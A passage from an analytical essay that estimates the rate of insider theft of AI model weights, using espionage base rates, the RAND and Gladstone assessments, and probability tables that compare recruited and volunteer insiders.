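The two methods give similar estimates, which is mildly reassuring, but neither measures theft of weights. Most trade secret thefts involve something easier to take, so the rate for weights could be lower. But the denominator of the AI developers' rate includes many employees who can't access the weights, so the rate among those who can could be higher. A range of 10 to 140 per million access holders a year is fair for checking other people's claims.

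### Are the laboratories exposed?

RAND and the consultancy Gladstone AI both conclude that AI laboratories are vulnerable. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including two insider-threat specialists, and compiled 38 ways to attack a laboratory's model weights. Five of these involve people: bribery or cooperation, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, pressuring the organization, and access that the organization approves. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but they disagreed much more about how feasible it is to recruit or place one.

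RAND scores each method by how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. The scores don't include the number of operations per year, so they can't be converted into a rate of betrayal. RAND's conclusion is compatible with any rate in the range. Even 10 per million per year would give a laboratory with 1,000 access holders a 5% chance of betrayal in five years, which is serious if the loss would affect national security. RAND also warns that counts of detected attacks systematically understate what advanced attackers do. This is a good reason to adjust the known rates upward, though not by an unlimited amount.

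Gladstone AI's claims are stronger. Its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, investigated in coordination with the State Department and spoke to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers. They told The Washington Times (2024) about employees working on laptops in coffee shops and running experiments without proper supervision. Edouard Harris said that American AI technology "is just being stolen on a routine basis". Google DeepMind responded that it takes security seriously, and the State Department said Gladstone's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views.

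To protect their sources, the Harrises did not say which laboratories had which failings, so outsiders can't check their claims. "Routine" theft could also include hacking and the loss of minor secrets. Suppose it meant one insider theft of weights a year across the industry. That would be five thefts in the 15,000 person-years assumed for 2021 to 2025, or 333 per million person-years. If every theft became public, the chance of seeing no public cases would be less than 1%. If only a quarter did, the chance would be 29%. Routine theft of weights by insiders is therefore plausible only if most of it stays secret.

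A laboratory's security official reportedly dismissed the danger of Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the laboratory's work. The Harrises are right that theft could go undetected this way. A thief who wants to keep his access has no reason to publish the results, and a buyer can learn from a stolen model without releasing a copy.

AI developers accept that insiders are a threat. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all take it into account. OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and nation-states, which is a claim about effort rather than effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues say that no single company can address state threats alone. None of these statements is evidence of how many malicious insiders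 there are.

Nowrasteh concludes that espionage does not justify broad measures such as a ban on travel and immigration from China, though he supports excluding individuals who pose a threat. His calculation covers ordinary commercial and government secrets, so it would need to be redone for AI model weights.

In a laboratory where half of the staff are foreign-born, an upper estimate is that they steal at six times the rate of the others. If the average rate is 10 per million a year, the rate for foreign-born access holders is then about 17 per million. The laboratory would have to exclude nearly 12,000 of them for five years to prevent one theft on average. At Alfozan's base salary, their pay over that period would total about $22 billion. Even if their work were worth no more than their salaries, a theft would have to do more than $22 billion in damage for exclusion to be worthwhile. At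 an average rate of 100 per million, that threshold falls to about $2.2 billion.

Nowrasteh's conclusion therefore holds easily at the lower rate. At the higher rate, it depends on how much harm a stolen model could do, and companies that hope for valuations above $1 trillion might put that harm in the billions. Even then, restricting who can copy the weights, regardless of nationality, costs far less than excluding half the staff and also protects against native-born thieves. The argument for exclusion is weaker still if the true ratio is below six, as it may well be.

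### 100 and 1,000 access holders

No laboratory publishes how many people hold access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers tell regulators how many people hold each level of access and give them records of security violations. Until they do, outsiders have to work with round numbers. The table applies the formula for the probability of at least one betrayal over five years.

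| Yearly rate per access holder | Per million | 100 access holders | 1,000 access holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 5% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 39% | 99% |

The evidence best supports the two middle rows. A rate of 1 in 100,000 is close to the known rates in the intelligence agencies and among AI developers. A rate of 1 in 10,000 requires large but plausible corrections for undiscovered and unannounced cases. It is also consistent with having no known weight thefts. At that rate, 15,000 person-years would produce 1.5 thefts on average, and the chance of seeing none would be 22% even if every theft became public.

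A rate of 1 in a million for AI researchers is hard to defend because it is half the corrected rate for all clearance holders, most of whom have passed a background investigation and have few secrets worth selling. It would mean that AI researchers are more trustworthy than cleared staff despite having more valuable secrets.

A rate of 1 in 1,000 seems too high. At that rate, the industry would have had about 15 weight thefts by the end of 2025. If a quarter of such thefts become public, the chance that none would be publicly known is about 2%. If only half as many people had access as assumed, the chance would be 15%, so the rate isn't completely ruled out. It could also apply in a future where states want the weights much more than they did in 2021. But nothing in the record so far supports a rate this high.

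### Recruits and volunteers

The table treats every access holder as an independent risk, so a laboratory with a tenth as many access holders has about a tenth of the risk. This assumption is reasonable for volunteers, who decide to steal for their own reasons, but less so for people whom a foreign service recruits. A service with a fixed number of officers can approach only a limited number of people each year, whether the laboratory has 200 access holders or 2,000.

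The two sources of risk can go into one formula:

chance of at least one successful theft = 1 − exp(−*s* × (*v* × *n* + *a* × *p*) × *T*)

Here *v* is the yearly rate of volunteering per access holder, *n* is the number of access holders, *a* is the number of approaches a year, and *p* is the chance that an approach produces a recruit. *s* is the chance that a willing insider gets the weights out, and *T* is the number of years.

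Suppose that 10 access holders per million volunteer each year. Suppose also that a foreign service makes four approaches a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success, though these approach figures are invented. The approaches would then produce an expected 0.02 recruits a year, or 0.1 over five years, regardless of the laboratory's size.

| Chance over five years | 200 access holders | 2,000 access holders |
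|---|---|---|
| A volunteer | 1% | 10% |
| A recruit | 10% | 10% |
| Either | 10% | 18% |
| A successful theft, if half of attempts succeed | 5% | 10% |

Cutting the number of access holders by 90% removes 90% of the risk from volunteers, but less than half of the total risk. Recruits alone amount to 100 per million access holders a year at the smaller laboratory, compared with 10 per million at the larger one. A per-person rate from a large organization can therefore be much too low for a small one that attracts the same attention.

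Recruitment risk may depend partly on staff size, because an intelligence service looks for people with a weakness it can use, and a larger staff contains more of them. NetClean found that about 1 in 500 employees had opened compromising material on a work computer, which gives a rough idea of how common such weaknesses are. At that rate, a staff of 2,000 has a 98% chance of including at least one such person, and a staff of 200 has a 33% chance. If a service needs only one, the smaller laboratory has about a third of the larger one's recruitment risk. It would have a tenth if the risk were proportional to staff size, and the same risk if size made no difference. A service must also find out who has access, so a laboratory can make recruitment harder by keeping their names secret.

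Little is known about how many insiders are recruited and how many volunteer. Foreign organizations made the first contact in a fifth to three fifths of CERT's foreign intellectual property cases. The Alfozan case shows why such cases are hard to classify. Even if everything prosecutors allege is true, Alfozan could have planted the recorder because someone asked him to, or on his own in the hope of impressing a future employer.

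If foreign services put as much effort into a laboratory as into an intelligence agency, the risk of betrayal at the laboratory could be much higher than a per-person rate suggests. An agency with 20,000 staff and a corrected rate of 20 betrayals per million people a year would have 0.4 betrayals a year. If recruits commit between a fifth and three fifths of these, foreign services gain between 0.08 and 0.24 recruits a year. Suppose they gain the same number at a laboratory with 1,000 access holders, where people volunteer at the agency's per-person rate. The chance of at least one betrayal there in five years is then between 38% and 71%, compared with 10% if the agency's per-person rate is applied to recruits as well as volunteers.

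The lack of known weight thefts is some evidence against a recruitment effort on that scale across the whole industry. Such an effort, aimed at all 12 companies with safety frameworks, would have produced between 5 and 14 recruits from 2021 to 2025. If each recruit stole weights and each theft had a one-in-four chance of becoming public, the chance of no known thefts would be between 3% and 30%. If the effort targeted only three companies, that chance would be between 41% and 74%. A few leading laboratories could therefore have faced an agency's level of recruitment without any theft becoming public.

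Not every willing insider succeeds. Among known American offenders who started between 1980 and 2015, 66% passed something on. The share would be 89% if there were three undiscovered successful spies for each known successful one. These offenders mostly had to remove documents or describe what they knew. Copying terabytes from a monitored system should be harder, but there are no data on how often it would work.

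An insider who fails unnoticed can also try again. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 49%, so a control that blocks a transfer without alerting anyone is much less useful than one that also identifies the person. For the laboratory with 2,000 access holders, permanently stopping half the would-be thieves would lower the expected number of thefts from 0.20 to 0.10, a slightly larger reduction than cutting the number of access holders to 200 would achieve.
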